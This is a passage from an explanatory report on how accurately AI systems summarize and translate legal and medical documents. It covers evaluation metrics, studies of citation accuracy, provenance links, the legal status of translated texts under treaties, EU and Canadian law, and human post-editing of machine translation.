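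The table uses Kendall's tau to show how closely some of the methods agreed with human ratings of accuracy in four of the collections. Tau compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the method and the human raters order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree and disagree equally often, and −1 if the method reverses every pair.

| Method | News | Research papers | Government reports | Patents |
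|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.33 | −0.80 |
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore (embeddings) | 0.53 | 0.52 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| SummaC-CV (entailment) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| Three LLM judges, average score | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Three LLM judges, majority vote | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

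No method did well on all four. SummaC-CV was the best on research papers, clearly ahead of the LLM judges, but it was useless on patents. The LLM judges were the best on news.

The patent results are less precise than they look. The published values match those that a ranking of five systems would produce, so they seem to show how well each method ranked five models rather than how well it judged 180 summaries. Five systems form only ten pairs, and a tau of 0.80 means that one pair was in the wrong order. Two unrelated rankings of five systems would have a tau of 0.80 or higher, or −0.80 or lower, about one time in twelve. Nguyen and colleagues tested around 20 scores, so chance alone could plausibly produce a few such results.

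ROUGE and BLEU both reward exact wording, but they ranked the same systems in nearly opposite orders. This weakens the researchers' argument that ROUGE did well on patents because exact terminology matters in legal texts, where a synonym can change the scope of a claim. The argument is still sensible, because a check for exact terms would catch errors such as one model's change of "RIBS", short for "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", to "bribs coordination".

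Nguyen and colleagues attribute the LLM judges' weaker results on research papers and government reports to length, which they give as about 27,000 words per document. But they also give an average of 105 words for XSum summaries, which are one sentence each, so the figures are probably character counts and the documents were closer to 4,500 words. The judges were small models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. Still, court judgments can exceed 4,500 words, and an LLM judge that does well on news articles may not do well on them.

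### Have LLMs solved summarization?

Several researchers have argued that LLMs have largely solved summarization. In 2023, Pu and colleagues found that people preferred LLM summaries to human-written ones and concluded that conventional summarization research was no longer necessary. Other studies found that LLM summaries contained fewer hallucinations than the human-written reference summaries. LLM judges also tend to score LLM summaries above human ones.

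*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* responds to this argument with a larger test, comparing human reference summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included very long Chinese fiction, recorded academic talks, news, popular science and European Union legal texts in 24 languages. Readers ranked the summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and placed the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

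The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness. The GPT-5.4 and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence. When the five models judged the summaries, excluding each model's verdicts on its own, they chose the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, even more often than the readers did.

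The earlier hallucination counts mostly came from checking summaries against the source alone, which penalizes background added on purpose. The team instead used four tools to check each summary's claims against outside sources. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average, depending on the tool.

The team also checked the summaries against the source alone, a stricter test that is more relevant to a statute or a discharge sheet. On this test, the human summaries fell below the models' average only on popular science, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. On the legal texts, they did at least as well as the average model.

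The choice of texts and human writers probably explains more of the difference from earlier results than the team's own explanation does. The team suggests that readers who give a single overall preference may reward fluent writing and overlook missing content. But the readers in the new study also gave overall rankings, and they preferred the human summaries. In a 2024 study of news, Zhang and colleagues found LLM summaries about as good as new ones by professional freelancers. When the 2026 team commissioned new human summaries for its own, mostly harder material, the human advantage grew.

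Both sides may therefore be right about different documents. LLMs may nearly match people on short news articles but still do worse on long or specialized texts. The 2026 study did not include clinical notes, and mixed results from hospitals in the Netherlands and Spain suggest that whether LLMs match people on them depends on the tool and on how carefully the doctors write. Companies have also released stronger models since the test, which may have narrowed the gap.

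## Links from a summary back to its source

A reader who doubts one sentence in a summary needs a provenance link, which points from that sentence to the passage and document version it came from. If the link is correct, opening it can save the reader a search through the whole document. A faithfulness score can't replace the link, because it rates the summary as a whole.

### What a link has to record

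According to the AI summary of the invented hospital record, a cardiologist started the blood thinner apixaban on day 2. A useful link from that statement to the record would have four parts.

| Part | In this example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Document | This patient's hospital record | The reader doesn't know where to look. |
| Version | The record as it stood on day 7 | The reader may see text that someone changed after the AI wrote the summary. |
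| Passage | The cardiologist's entry for day 2 | The reader has to search the whole record. |
| Statement | "A cardiologist started apixaban" | The reader can't tell which claim the entry is meant to support. |

Many systems don't pinpoint the source passage that supports a statement. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on linking AI-written text to evidence. The links led to a whole document in 43% of the papers, to a paragraph in 40%, and to a single sentence in only 12%. A link to a whole document is almost useless if the document is a 3,760-line deposition.

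### Official identifiers and signed copies

The version a summary links to matters most for laws, because legislatures amend them. If a summary gives a notice period of 30 days and the legislature later changes it to 60, a link to the current text makes a faithful summary look wrong.

The European Union and a number of European countries use the European Legislation Identifier (ELI) to give laws stable web addresses. An address can include the type of law, its year and number, the article and the date of the version. Akoma Ntoso, an international format for legal and parliamentary documents, labels the parts of a text, giving each section and paragraph its own identifier so that software can find it. It also distinguishes a law in general from a particular version or translation of it. Together, ELI and Akoma Ntoso can identify the document, version and passage that a summary links to.

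A digital signature can show that a copy is genuine, which an identifier can't. The US Government Publishing Office signs PDFs of federal laws and many other official documents. Its software computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The reader's PDF program computes the fingerprint again and uses a public key to check it against the signature. If someone has changed "may" to "must" in the file, the new fingerprint won't match the signature.

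A valid signature proves who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the law is still in force, because an old version keeps its signature after an amendment. It also doesn't prove that a summary of the file is accurate. An AI system can read an authentic copy of the tenant rule and still wrongly write that a tenant "must leave once" the landlord has given notice. If the publisher signed that summary too, the signature would prove who published it, but not that it was correct.

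### How systems attach links

Many systems write citations along with the text. The LLM predicts each citation marker the same way it predicts any other token, so the marker can be wrong.

Other systems write the text first and then search the source for passages that support it. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches, mostly using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Human assessors found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those with citations written with the text.

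Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, found more of a trade-off between adding citations after writing an answer and citing while writing it. They had three LLMs answer patients' questions using excerpts from hospital notes, in which clinicians had marked the sentences essential to each answer. Llama 4 cited 48% of the essential sentences when it added citations afterwards, compared with 42% when it cited as it wrote. But only 57% of the sentences it cited afterwards were essential, compared with 62% of those it cited as it wrote. The other two models showed the same pattern.

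A stricter design makes the system quote the source, and a simple program then checks that the exact words appear there. This string matching catches invented quotations without relying on an AI's judgment, but it misses real quotations that are misleading out of context. For example, the words "the landlord has given 30 days' written notice" appear in the tenant rule, but quoting them without "unless" turns a condition into a fact. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.8% of word-for-word snippets in one AI research system and 6.4% in another had lost context they needed.

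For translations, the equivalent of a citation is sentence alignment, which pairs each source sentence with the sentence or sentences that translate it. Software can do this by comparing sentence lengths or by using embeddings to match meanings across languages. Because a translation should carry over everything, a source sentence without a match was probably omitted, and software can flag it. But alignment won't catch a missing word. If a translation dropped "written" from the tenant rule, the sentence would still pair with its original, and a tenant who can't read the original wouldn't notice.

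### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that researchers still use:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose the summary of the hospital record had these links:

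| Statement | Linked entries |
|---|---|
| The patient came in with atrial fibrillation. | Day 1 (supports it) |
| On day 2, a cardiologist started apixaban to prevent a stroke. | Day 2 (supports it), day 4 (does not) |
| The patient's heart rate came under control, and the patient went home on day 7. | Day 5 (does not support it) |

Two of the three statements are fully supported, so recall is 67%. Two of the four links support their statement, so precision is 50%. A link that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's other links supply the rest. For example, "The patient took apixaban from day 2 to day 5" needs both the entry that started the drug and the one that stopped it.

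A system could reach perfect recall by linking every statement in the summary to every entry in the record, but its precision would fall sharply and the reader would have to read the whole record anyway. Researchers therefore report both recall and precision.

The scores also depend on which statements a citation is assumed to cover. Liu and colleagues count a citation only for the sentence that contains it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so the same text could score differently under the two methods. Saxena and colleagues define "recall" differently, as the share of the citations in a reference answer that a system finds.

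### Right passage, wrong claim

Readers are less likely to notice that a linked passage doesn't support a claim when the passage is relevant to it. In one of Soni and Demner-Fushman's cases, an 88-year-old woman in intensive care had low oxygen levels, so the hospital ordered a chest X-ray, which showed that she was developing pneumonia. Llama 4 wrote that the X-ray "indicated low oxygen levels", which an X-ray can't do, and cited the correct sentences. A relative who opened the link would find the X-ray, the oxygen and the pneumonia all mentioned, and could easily conclude that the answer was right.

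Onweller and colleagues measured how often this happens when AI systems search the web and write reports with citations. They tested 14 models, using an LLM judge to decide whether each cited page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows seven of the models, including the commercial models that scored highest and lowest on factual support.

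| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the citations less accurate. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

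Some of the failures may be errors by the judge, which counted a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. The judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page when it assessed topics. If the same limit applied when it checked facts, it would have missed any support further down the page.

Other tests give different rates. In *ReportBench* (2025), 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI Deep Research and 73% of those from Gemini Deep Research were consistent with their sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that, on medical questions, about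 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These rates may not apply to newer models.

All of these systems had to find their own sources, but someone who wants a court letter summarized supplies the document. Summarizing a supplied document is easier, and the evidence on it is more encouraging. Hirsch and colleagues tested three research systems that divide the work among several AI agents. Citation recall in the final reports was 59%, 29% and 7%. But the agents that summarized one web page at a time made mistakes in only 0.9% of sampled sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. An agent that summarized several pages together made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences.

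These rates are approximate, because the LLM judge's labels matched those of human annotators for only 76% of 50 sampled sentences. Web pages are also usually much shorter than hospital records. Still, the results suggest linking each statement directly to the original instead of to an intermediate summary. Citation precision rose from 88% to 94% when Hirsch and colleagues gave the agent writing the final report snippets of the original pages instead of another agent's notes.

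### What links can't reveal

If someone removed the link to day 4 in the hospital example and linked the last statement to day 7 instead, precision and recall would both be 100%, but the summary would still omit the order to stop apixaban. Each link starts from a statement in the summary, so nothing links to the omitted order.

Soni and Demner-Fushman found a real case of this. A relative had asked about a patient with liver disease and a build-up of fluid. Llama 4 listed the patient's diuretics, with doses and correct citations, and the notes supported every fact it gave. But it didn't mention that doctors had drained fluid from the patient's chest.

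Links in the other direction, from source to summary, can help a little. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes software that can highlight every passage of the source that the summary covers, leaving omitted passages unmarked. This is practical for the 300-word medical notes used in the paper. In a full hospital record, nearly everything would be unmarked, because even doctors' own summaries directly include only about 6% of the record's sentences, by Lin and colleagues' count.

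To find the omissions that matter, software needs a list of important facts that doesn't come from the summary. In a prototype that Farzi and colleagues built for legal depositions, an LLM first extracts key facts from the transcript, each with the page and line numbers where the testimony begins and ends. It then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. A lawyer can click on a missing fact to read the testimony and decide whether to add it.

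The prototype also checks the summary's citations. For example, it marks the citation for the unsupported "life insurance policy" as insufficient. If a lawyer has two summaries of the same deposition, the software shows which facts appear in both, only one, or neither.

This design is promising because it checks for both omissions and unsupported claims. But Farzi and colleagues present it as a demonstration without participants, so they don't show whether it helps lawyers catch more errors or work faster. It also relies on an LLM to choose the key facts. If the LLM overlooks an answer on page 210 that withdraws an earlier one, the software won't list that answer as missing.

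### Whether links help, and whether readers open them

The best evidence that links help readers comes from a study of patients' medical notes. Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, and showed them notes beside GPT-4 summaries. When the links were on, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. On questions about facts the summary had got wrong, participants answered 70% correctly with links and 12.5% without, and took an average of 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9.

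On summaries that experts had checked, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (90% against 75%). Participants were about as confident without the links as with them, even on questions where they did much worse without them. This suggests that readers don't notice when they need to check.

Doctors reviewed 159 links and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 had small differences in meaning and 12 were wrong. Checking one 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word note took an expert 10 to 25 minutes, which is far longer than it takes to read the note.

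The participants had been told about the links and had questions to answer. In everyday use, people seldom open sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

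The 1% figure is rough because Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and it recorded only the first three links in each summary. The comparison with ordinary searches also doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking, because longer searches and questions produce summaries more often. Many of the searches were probably casual, and someone facing eviction has a much stronger reason to open the statute.

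Professionals report checking more often, but the evidence is limited. *RefVerifier* (2026) surveyed 11 people who had tried a tool for verifying citations in scientific manuscripts. Six said they often inspect cited sources when they review a paper, three said sometimes and two said rarely. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some doctors said they opened the references that an AI tool gave, while others relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling. These are all self-reports, and people may overstate how often they check.

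If the source passage appeared beside the statement, readers would at least not have to leave the page. When Kambhamettu and colleagues let participants read their own medical notes this way, three tried every link in the summary. But they knew that researchers were watching, and nobody appears to have measured how often patients use such links at home.

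## Which language version counts in law

If someone acts on a translation that differs from its source text, a court may have to decide which wording binds them. That depends on which language versions are authentic, meaning legally binding. In a contract or treaty, one version may prevail over the others. In much multilingual legislation, several versions are equally authentic. Many official translations have no legal force and are provided only for information.

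### One version prevails

Suppose a lease is in English and Polish, with a clause that reads, "If the two versions differ, the English version prevails." The English version requires 30 days' written notice, but the Polish version is an AI translation that omits the word "written". If the landlord gives notice by phone, a court that applies the clause will hold the notice invalid. The clause can also work against the tenant, who would normally get only 30 days' notice even if the Polish version mistakenly required 60.

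Under Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the parties to a treaty can also agree that one language version prevails if the versions diverge. A translation made afterwards is authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree.

When only one language version counts, a court interprets that text and treats translations as evidence at most. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate part of Nicaragua's San Juan River *con objetos de comercio*. Hansen-Lohrey notes in *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* (2025) that only the Spanish text was authentic and that the two countries disagreed about how to translate the phrase. Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce", which would cover boats carrying paying tourists, while Nicaragua read it as "with articles of trade", which would cover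 only goods.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) adopted Costa Rica's reading in 2009, partly because the English translations of the treaty that both countries had sent to an arbitrator in 1887 used "for the purposes of commerce". Neither translation had legal force, but Nicaragua's was evidence of how it had once understood the Spanish text.

### Several versions count equally

If a treaty has several authentic texts and none prevails, they are equally authoritative under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and are presumed to mean the same thing. When a comparison reveals a difference, a court first applies the ordinary rules of interpretation, reading the words in their context and considering the treaty's purpose. If the difference remains, the court adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of that purpose, regardless of how many language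 versions support each reading.

Hansen-Lohrey describes four cases in which judges or arbitrators had to deal with such a difference.

| Case | Wording at issue | Meaning adopted |
|---|---|---|
| *Elettronica Sicula* (ICJ, 1989) | English "interests"; Italian *diritti reali*, roughly "property rights" | The narrower Italian one |
| *Softwood Lumber* (World Trade Organization, 2004) | English "goods"; French *biens* and Spanish *bienes*, which are broader | The broader one, which covers standing trees |
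| *Young Loan* (arbitration, 1980) | English "depreciated"; German *Abwertung*, roughly "devaluation" | The narrower German one |
| *Georgia v Russia* (ICJ, 2011) | A dispute that "is not settled"; French *n'aura pas été réglé*, "will not have been settled" | The states must have tried to settle it first |

The narrower meaning prevailed in two of these cases and the broader one in another, so a reader can't predict the result by choosing the most cautious version. In *Elettronica Sicula*, the judges chose the narrow meaning while accepting that the broad one better fitted the treaty's general purpose. Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that Article 33 provides only a "veneer of certainty".

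Language versions of a law can differ in meaning even when their terms are standard dictionary translations of each other. Africa's 1969 refugee convention protects people who flee serious disturbances to "public order", which is *ordre public* in French and *al-nizam al-'amm* in Arabic. According to Hansen-Lohrey, the English term covers peace and safety, the French term also covers the protection of individual rights, and the Arabic term extends further to public morality. Someone reading a machine translation from Arabic would see "public order" and have no reason to suspect that the Arabic might protect more people.

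Crevon and Legum (2022) think an authentic version of a treaty deserves equal weight even when the negotiations took place in another language. Mexico and Slovakia negotiated a 2007 investment treaty in English, and neither delegation spoke the other's language, but the Spanish and Slovak versions are authentic too. Crevon and Legum would give them equal weight because the Mexican Senate approved the Spanish text and Slovak legislators presumably read the Slovak one. This is also a reason not to give an AI translation the same status automatically, since nobody with the power to make law has agreed to its wording until a legislature adopts it.

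The European Union publishes its regulations in 24 official languages, all equally authentic. In *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969), the EU's Court of Justice considered a scheme that sold cheap butter to people on welfare. The German version required a coupon with the buyer's name on it, while the French version required only an "individualised" coupon. A German recipient objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper. The court compared the versions and chose the less burdensome reading. The coupon therefore did not need a name, although anyone reading only the official German text would have thought it did.

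Treating languages equally also takes time. Euronews' *French blockade looms over EU plan to speed up trade deals* (2026) reports that France may block a European Commission plan to fast-track trade deals in English.

In Canada, the English and French versions of federal statutes are equally authoritative, and courts look for a meaning that both share. The Supreme Court of Canada did this in *R. v. Daoust* (2004), a money-laundering case against two people who had bought goods from an undercover police officer, believing them stolen. The English version listed several acts, such as transferring property, and ended with the catch-all "otherwise deals with". The French version had no such phrase. The court adopted the narrower French meaning, which did not cover buying, and upheld the acquittals.

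The phrase missing from the French text in *Daoust* helped the accused because Parliament had enacted that text, which made the omission part of the law. If an AI translation of the English version had dropped the same phrase, the omission would have had no legal force, and a reader who relied on the translation would still have been guilty.

### Translations for information only

India's Supreme Court states in a disclaimer on its translated judgments that the translation is to help the people in the case understand the judgment, and that only the English version is authentic. An error such as "holiday approved" for "leave granted" therefore does not change anyone's legal rights, although it may confuse the person the translation was meant to help.

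The rules for the European unitary patent are more elaborate because their drafters expected people to use machine translation. This single patent covers 18 EU countries, according to the Austrian Patent Office's *Unitary patent*. The European Patent Office (EPO) grants it in English, French or German, and publishes the claims, which define what the patent protects, in all three. *Translation requirements for the Unitary Patent*, a guide by the law firm Reddie & Grose, says the EPO expects people who read none of these languages to rely on machine translations.

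*Council Regulation (EU) No 1260/2012* (Council of the European Union, 2012) sets the language rules. Under its preamble, machine translations serve only for information and should have no legal effect. In a hypothetical dispute, a German-language patent protects a bicycle lamp with a housing of "metal or plastic". A machine translation into Portuguese omits "or plastic". A small company in Lisbon relies on the translation and starts selling plastic lamps, and the patent owner sues.

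Article 4 lets the company demand a full translation of the patent at the owner's expense. The company can choose an official language of either the country where the alleged infringement happened or the country where it is based. The court can demand another translation into the language of its proceedings, which is increasingly English. The court still uses the German text to decide whether the company infringed the patent, so the faulty translation is no defence.

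However, the company may pay less in damages. The court must consider whether, before receiving the owner's translation, the company knew or had reasonable grounds to know that it was infringing. This applies particularly to smaller companies, individuals, universities and non-profit organizations. The Regulation doesn't specify whether the damages should fall, or by how much.

A translation without legal effect can still influence a case. The faulty Portuguese version would probably be the company's best evidence that it acted in good faith. This argument may become harder to make as machine translation improves, because a court could expect a company to have consulted a free and usually reliable translation.

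It is not entirely clear that the translation for a dispute must be done by a human. The preamble states that it "should not be carried out by automated means", but Article 4 requires only a "full translation". In EU law, a preamble helps courts interpret the articles but does not create duties by itself. A court would probably follow the preamble here, since nothing in Article 4 contradicts it.

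### The patent system's unfinished transition

For now, the owner of a unitary patent must also file one full translation when requesting unitary protection. A patent in French or German needs an English translation, and a patent in English needs one in any other official EU language. The preamble rules out automated translation here too. But according to *A guide to the UPC and the UP* by the law firm Bird & Bird, the EPO accepts output from its own machine translation system, Patent Translate. The firm adds that only the Court of Justice can decide whether this complies with the Regulation.

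Kluwer Patent Blog's *A new European patent landscape* (2023) points out that nobody checks the quality of the filed translations. According to the preamble, one purpose of these translations was to help train the EPO's system on good human work. An owner who files Patent Translate output defeats that purpose, because the filing provides only the system's own output as training material.

The requirement is temporary, but official descriptions differ on how long it lasts. The EPO's *Translation arrangements and compensation scheme* describes a period of six years that "may be extended" to a maximum of 12, while the Austrian Patent Office gives 12 years. Under the Regulation, the period lasts 12 years without needing an extension, unless the EU ends it earlier. The first review of machine translation quality takes place after six years. A patent owner who relied on the EPO's summary could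 wrongly expect the requirement to end after six years unless extended.

The Regulation has applied since June 1, 2023, so the first review is due in June 2029, with further reviews every two years. An independent committee of EPO representatives and patent users will assess whether good machine translations are available in all the EU's official languages. The European Commission can then propose ending the transition early. Otherwise, the transition ends in June 2035. As of December 2026, the requirement still applies.

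After that, people who read none of the EPO's three languages will have only machine translations unless a dispute arises. Spain, which has not joined the system, challenged the language rules in court. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in *Spain v Council* (2015) and accepted that the rules pursued the legitimate aim of making patent protection cheaper and easier to obtain.

### When a government hasn't published the rule

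Although a company can infringe a patent it can't read, an EU government can't fine it for breaking an EU regulation that the EU hasn't officially published in that country's language. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Skoma-Lux sro v Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007). Czech customs officials fined Skoma-Lux, a wine importer, for giving incorrect information about a red wine's classification. Two of the seven alleged offences took place in May 2004, after the Czech Republic joined the EU. The officials relied partly on an EU customs regulation that did not appear in Czech in the EU's Official Journal until August 27.

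The court held that the Czech version of the rules could not be enforced against individuals before its official publication, even if an online version later proved consistent with the published one. The officials had reasonably pointed out that a Czech version had been on the EU's legal website since November 2003 and that the company could have read the rules at a customs office. They also said that the company, which had worked in international trade for years, knew the rules.

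The Official Journal's electronic edition has been authentic since 2013, so online publication is no longer the obstacle. But the reasoning would still exclude an AI translation. If the EU had published a regulation in every official language except Czech, Czech officials couldn't fine people for breaking it on the basis of a machine translation, even a perfect one.

The protection has limits. The unpublished regulation still bound the Czech state and remained valid in countries where the EU had published it properly. Governments did not have to reopen final decisions based on such rules, except in rare cases involving fundamental rights. The judgment also covers only publication in a country's official language, so a Somali speaker in Prague can't avoid a fine by arguing that the rule doesn't exist in Somali.

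### A witness letter translated by ChatGPT

In court, a translation can also serve as evidence of what a witness said. In *AA v SOSHD*, Lee (2026) describes a UK immigration tribunal's decision of October 5, 2026. A witness known as YR had written a letter supporting an Egyptian asylum seeker's account of belonging to the Muslim Brotherhood. YR first told the judge that his daughter had translated the letter into English. But the English version ended with an offer, typical of a chatbot, to adapt the text into a formal affidavit or use more neutral wording.

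When the judge asked about this, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT, and that his daughter had then compared the two versions. The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had noticed the sentence but the solicitors who filed the letter had not.

The decision does not establish that AI translations are acceptable evidence. The representative who challenged YR's account argued that YR had gone further than the asylum seeker's own evidence about his political involvement. The representative never argued that the use of AI made the letter less reliable, so the judge did not have to rule on that point. A First-tier Tribunal decision also doesn't bind other judges.

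Another tribunal might be less accommodating. In a separate asylum appeal that reached the Upper Tribunal, a judge had noted that some documents came without a translator's statement confirming their accuracy. YR's letter had no statement of truth either, but YR was there to answer questions. It was also lucky that the leftover sentence showed the judge a chatbot had been involved, since a wrong word in the translation would not have revealed this.

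### When the reader can't read the version that counts

A court can use a prevailing-version clause to decide which version to follow once a dispute begins, but it is much less useful to a tenant who reads only Polish. Even if the clause appears in Polish, the tenant learns only that the versions may differ, not where. A tenant who mistakes a phone call for valid notice may move out and never learn that the English lease gave them the right to stay. Such a clause would be nearly useless on a discharge sheet, because a later ruling cannot undo a wrong dose.

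Even people with lawyers and experts may depend on a translation of the version that counts. Crevon and Legum describe three arbitrations over an investment treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan, whose English and Russian texts were equally authentic. The arbitrators had to decide whether investors needed to go to the local courts before starting arbitration. None of them spoke Russian, so they relied on English translations supplied by the parties.

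In *Kiliç*, the tribunal found the translated Russian text clear and held that investors had to go to court first. The *Muhammet Çap* tribunal found both texts ambiguous and held that investors could choose. The *İçkale* tribunal used a different translation from the one in *Kiliç*, heard from language experts and held that investors had to go to court first, but two members dissented in part. Crevon and Legum count these as three different conclusions, although *Kiliç* and *İçkale* had the same practical result. They also note that arbitrators can't easily reject a translation on which both sides agree, especially if they can't read the original.

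Despite the complaint that these clauses fail readers, there is a good reason for them: a fixed text gives everyone something against which to correct errors. If the Polish lease is wrong, an adviser can compare it with the English one and tell the tenant what the landlord owes. If every AI translation had equal force, a landlord and tenant who used different chatbots could each have a binding lease with different terms. The Czech court in *Skoma-Lux* similarly warned that competing unofficial translations would increase legal uncertainty.

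There are good reasons for one version to count in law, but they don't justify leaving readers to discover alone that their translation differs from it. Whoever supplies the translation could add a warning at the top in the reader's language, name someone who can explain the original, and have a qualified person check the deadlines and duties. Another approach, used in the patent rules, is to consider what the reader could have known before deciding the consequences of a mistake. A landlord who supplied a faulty translation has a weaker claim to the tenant's money than one whose tenant ignored an accurate lease, and a contract or statute could spell out that difference.

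### Whether these rules cover AI summaries

The rules on language versions barely apply to summaries. Article 33 covers the authentic texts of a treaty, and the patent Regulation covers translations. An English summary of an English document is neither. It still has no binding force, because legislatures enact statutes and parties sign contracts, not summaries of them. But someone misled by a summary has no equivalent of the right to a full translation at the patent owner's expense.

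People who rely on an AI summary of a patent in their own language might have a weaker excuse for misunderstanding it than people who can't read the original. A Portuguese company that can't read German can plausibly argue that it didn't know what a German-language patent covered. If a German company relied on an AI summary of the same patent, a court could reply that it should have read the patent's claims.

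The gap is larger when an official reads a summary instead of the document. In April 2026, the UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, introduced a tool that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, writes that claimants can correct the transcript but can't see the summary that the decision maker reads. The Home Office checked 203 summaries, and 45 (about 22%) failed. It has not published its marking form, so it is unclear how serious the failures were.

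*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office doesn't tell claimants when AI has summarized their case. If the summary leaves out a threat or an arrest, the claimant can still point to the transcript on appeal. But they would have to work out from the refusal letter that the decision maker had missed that event, without knowing that a summary existed.

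## Human review of machine translations

A hospital or court can have a translator check each machine translation against the source text and correct errors before they lead to a dispute or an injury. Translators call this post-editing.

### What the reviewer does

A post-editor correcting the Polish lease that omits the word "written" reads each English sentence and then its Polish translation. They check that every condition, number, name and negation has carried over, and restore the missing word. They also check the lease as a whole, such as whether the same Polish word stands for "tenant" throughout. Someone who reads only the Polish could fix an awkward phrase but would not notice the missing word, because the sentence is complete without it.

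In light post-editing, the translator corrects only what is wrong or unintelligible. In full post-editing, the translator also revises the style until the text reads like a human translation. In both, the translator can restore a condition that the machine left out, but only by comparing every sentence with the source.

A good reviewer needs more than knowledge of two languages. US health regulations define a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can translate accurately and impartially "without changes, omissions, or additions", and keeps clients' information confidential. The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services warned hospitals in *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) that an employee's own claim to be proficient is not enough.

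A useful record of the review includes the version of the source text, the translation tool and its version, the uncorrected output, the corrected text, the reviewer's name and the date. If someone later finds an error, the hospital or court can tell whether the machine or the reviewer introduced it, and which other documents might contain it. The judge in the UK asylum case had no such record and had to ask the witness how he had translated his letter.

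### What post-editing achieves

Post-editing is usually faster than translating from scratch. In the English–Spanish test of government legal documents, post-editing took significantly less time than human translation, and the corrected machine translations scored about as well as the human ones. The researchers used keystroke-logging software to measure how long each text took and how much typing and deleting it required.

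Keystrokes are a poor measure of how carefully a translator reads. Translators type nothing when they skip a sentence, but they also type nothing when they compare it with its source and find it correct.

Poirier and Roy (2022) reviewed earlier studies, which also found that post-editing saved time. But those studies judged quality only by whether the language was correct or by an overall impression, so they are weak evidence that post-editors restore missing conditions. Among students, post-editing improved the work of weaker translators and made that of stronger ones worse, perhaps because everyone tends to stay close to the wording of a ready-made draft.

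The French-language news agency La Presse Canadienne developed its own translation system, Ultrad, in 2018, and people review all of its translations from English into French. Poirier and Roy examined the reviewed articles, partly by running them through the grammar checker Antidote, and concluded that human post-editing was indispensable but not infallible. Antidote checks only the French text, so it can't detect when a translation omits a fact from the English original.

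Few studies have counted the serious errors that post-editors leave in legal or medical texts, but related tests suggest that reviewers miss many. In Yandex's English–Russian test, a professional linguist found 65% of the serious errors that two colleagues had marked, although the linguists may have disagreed about whether some of the rest were errors. Clinicians who checked AI summaries without help caught about half of the omissions.

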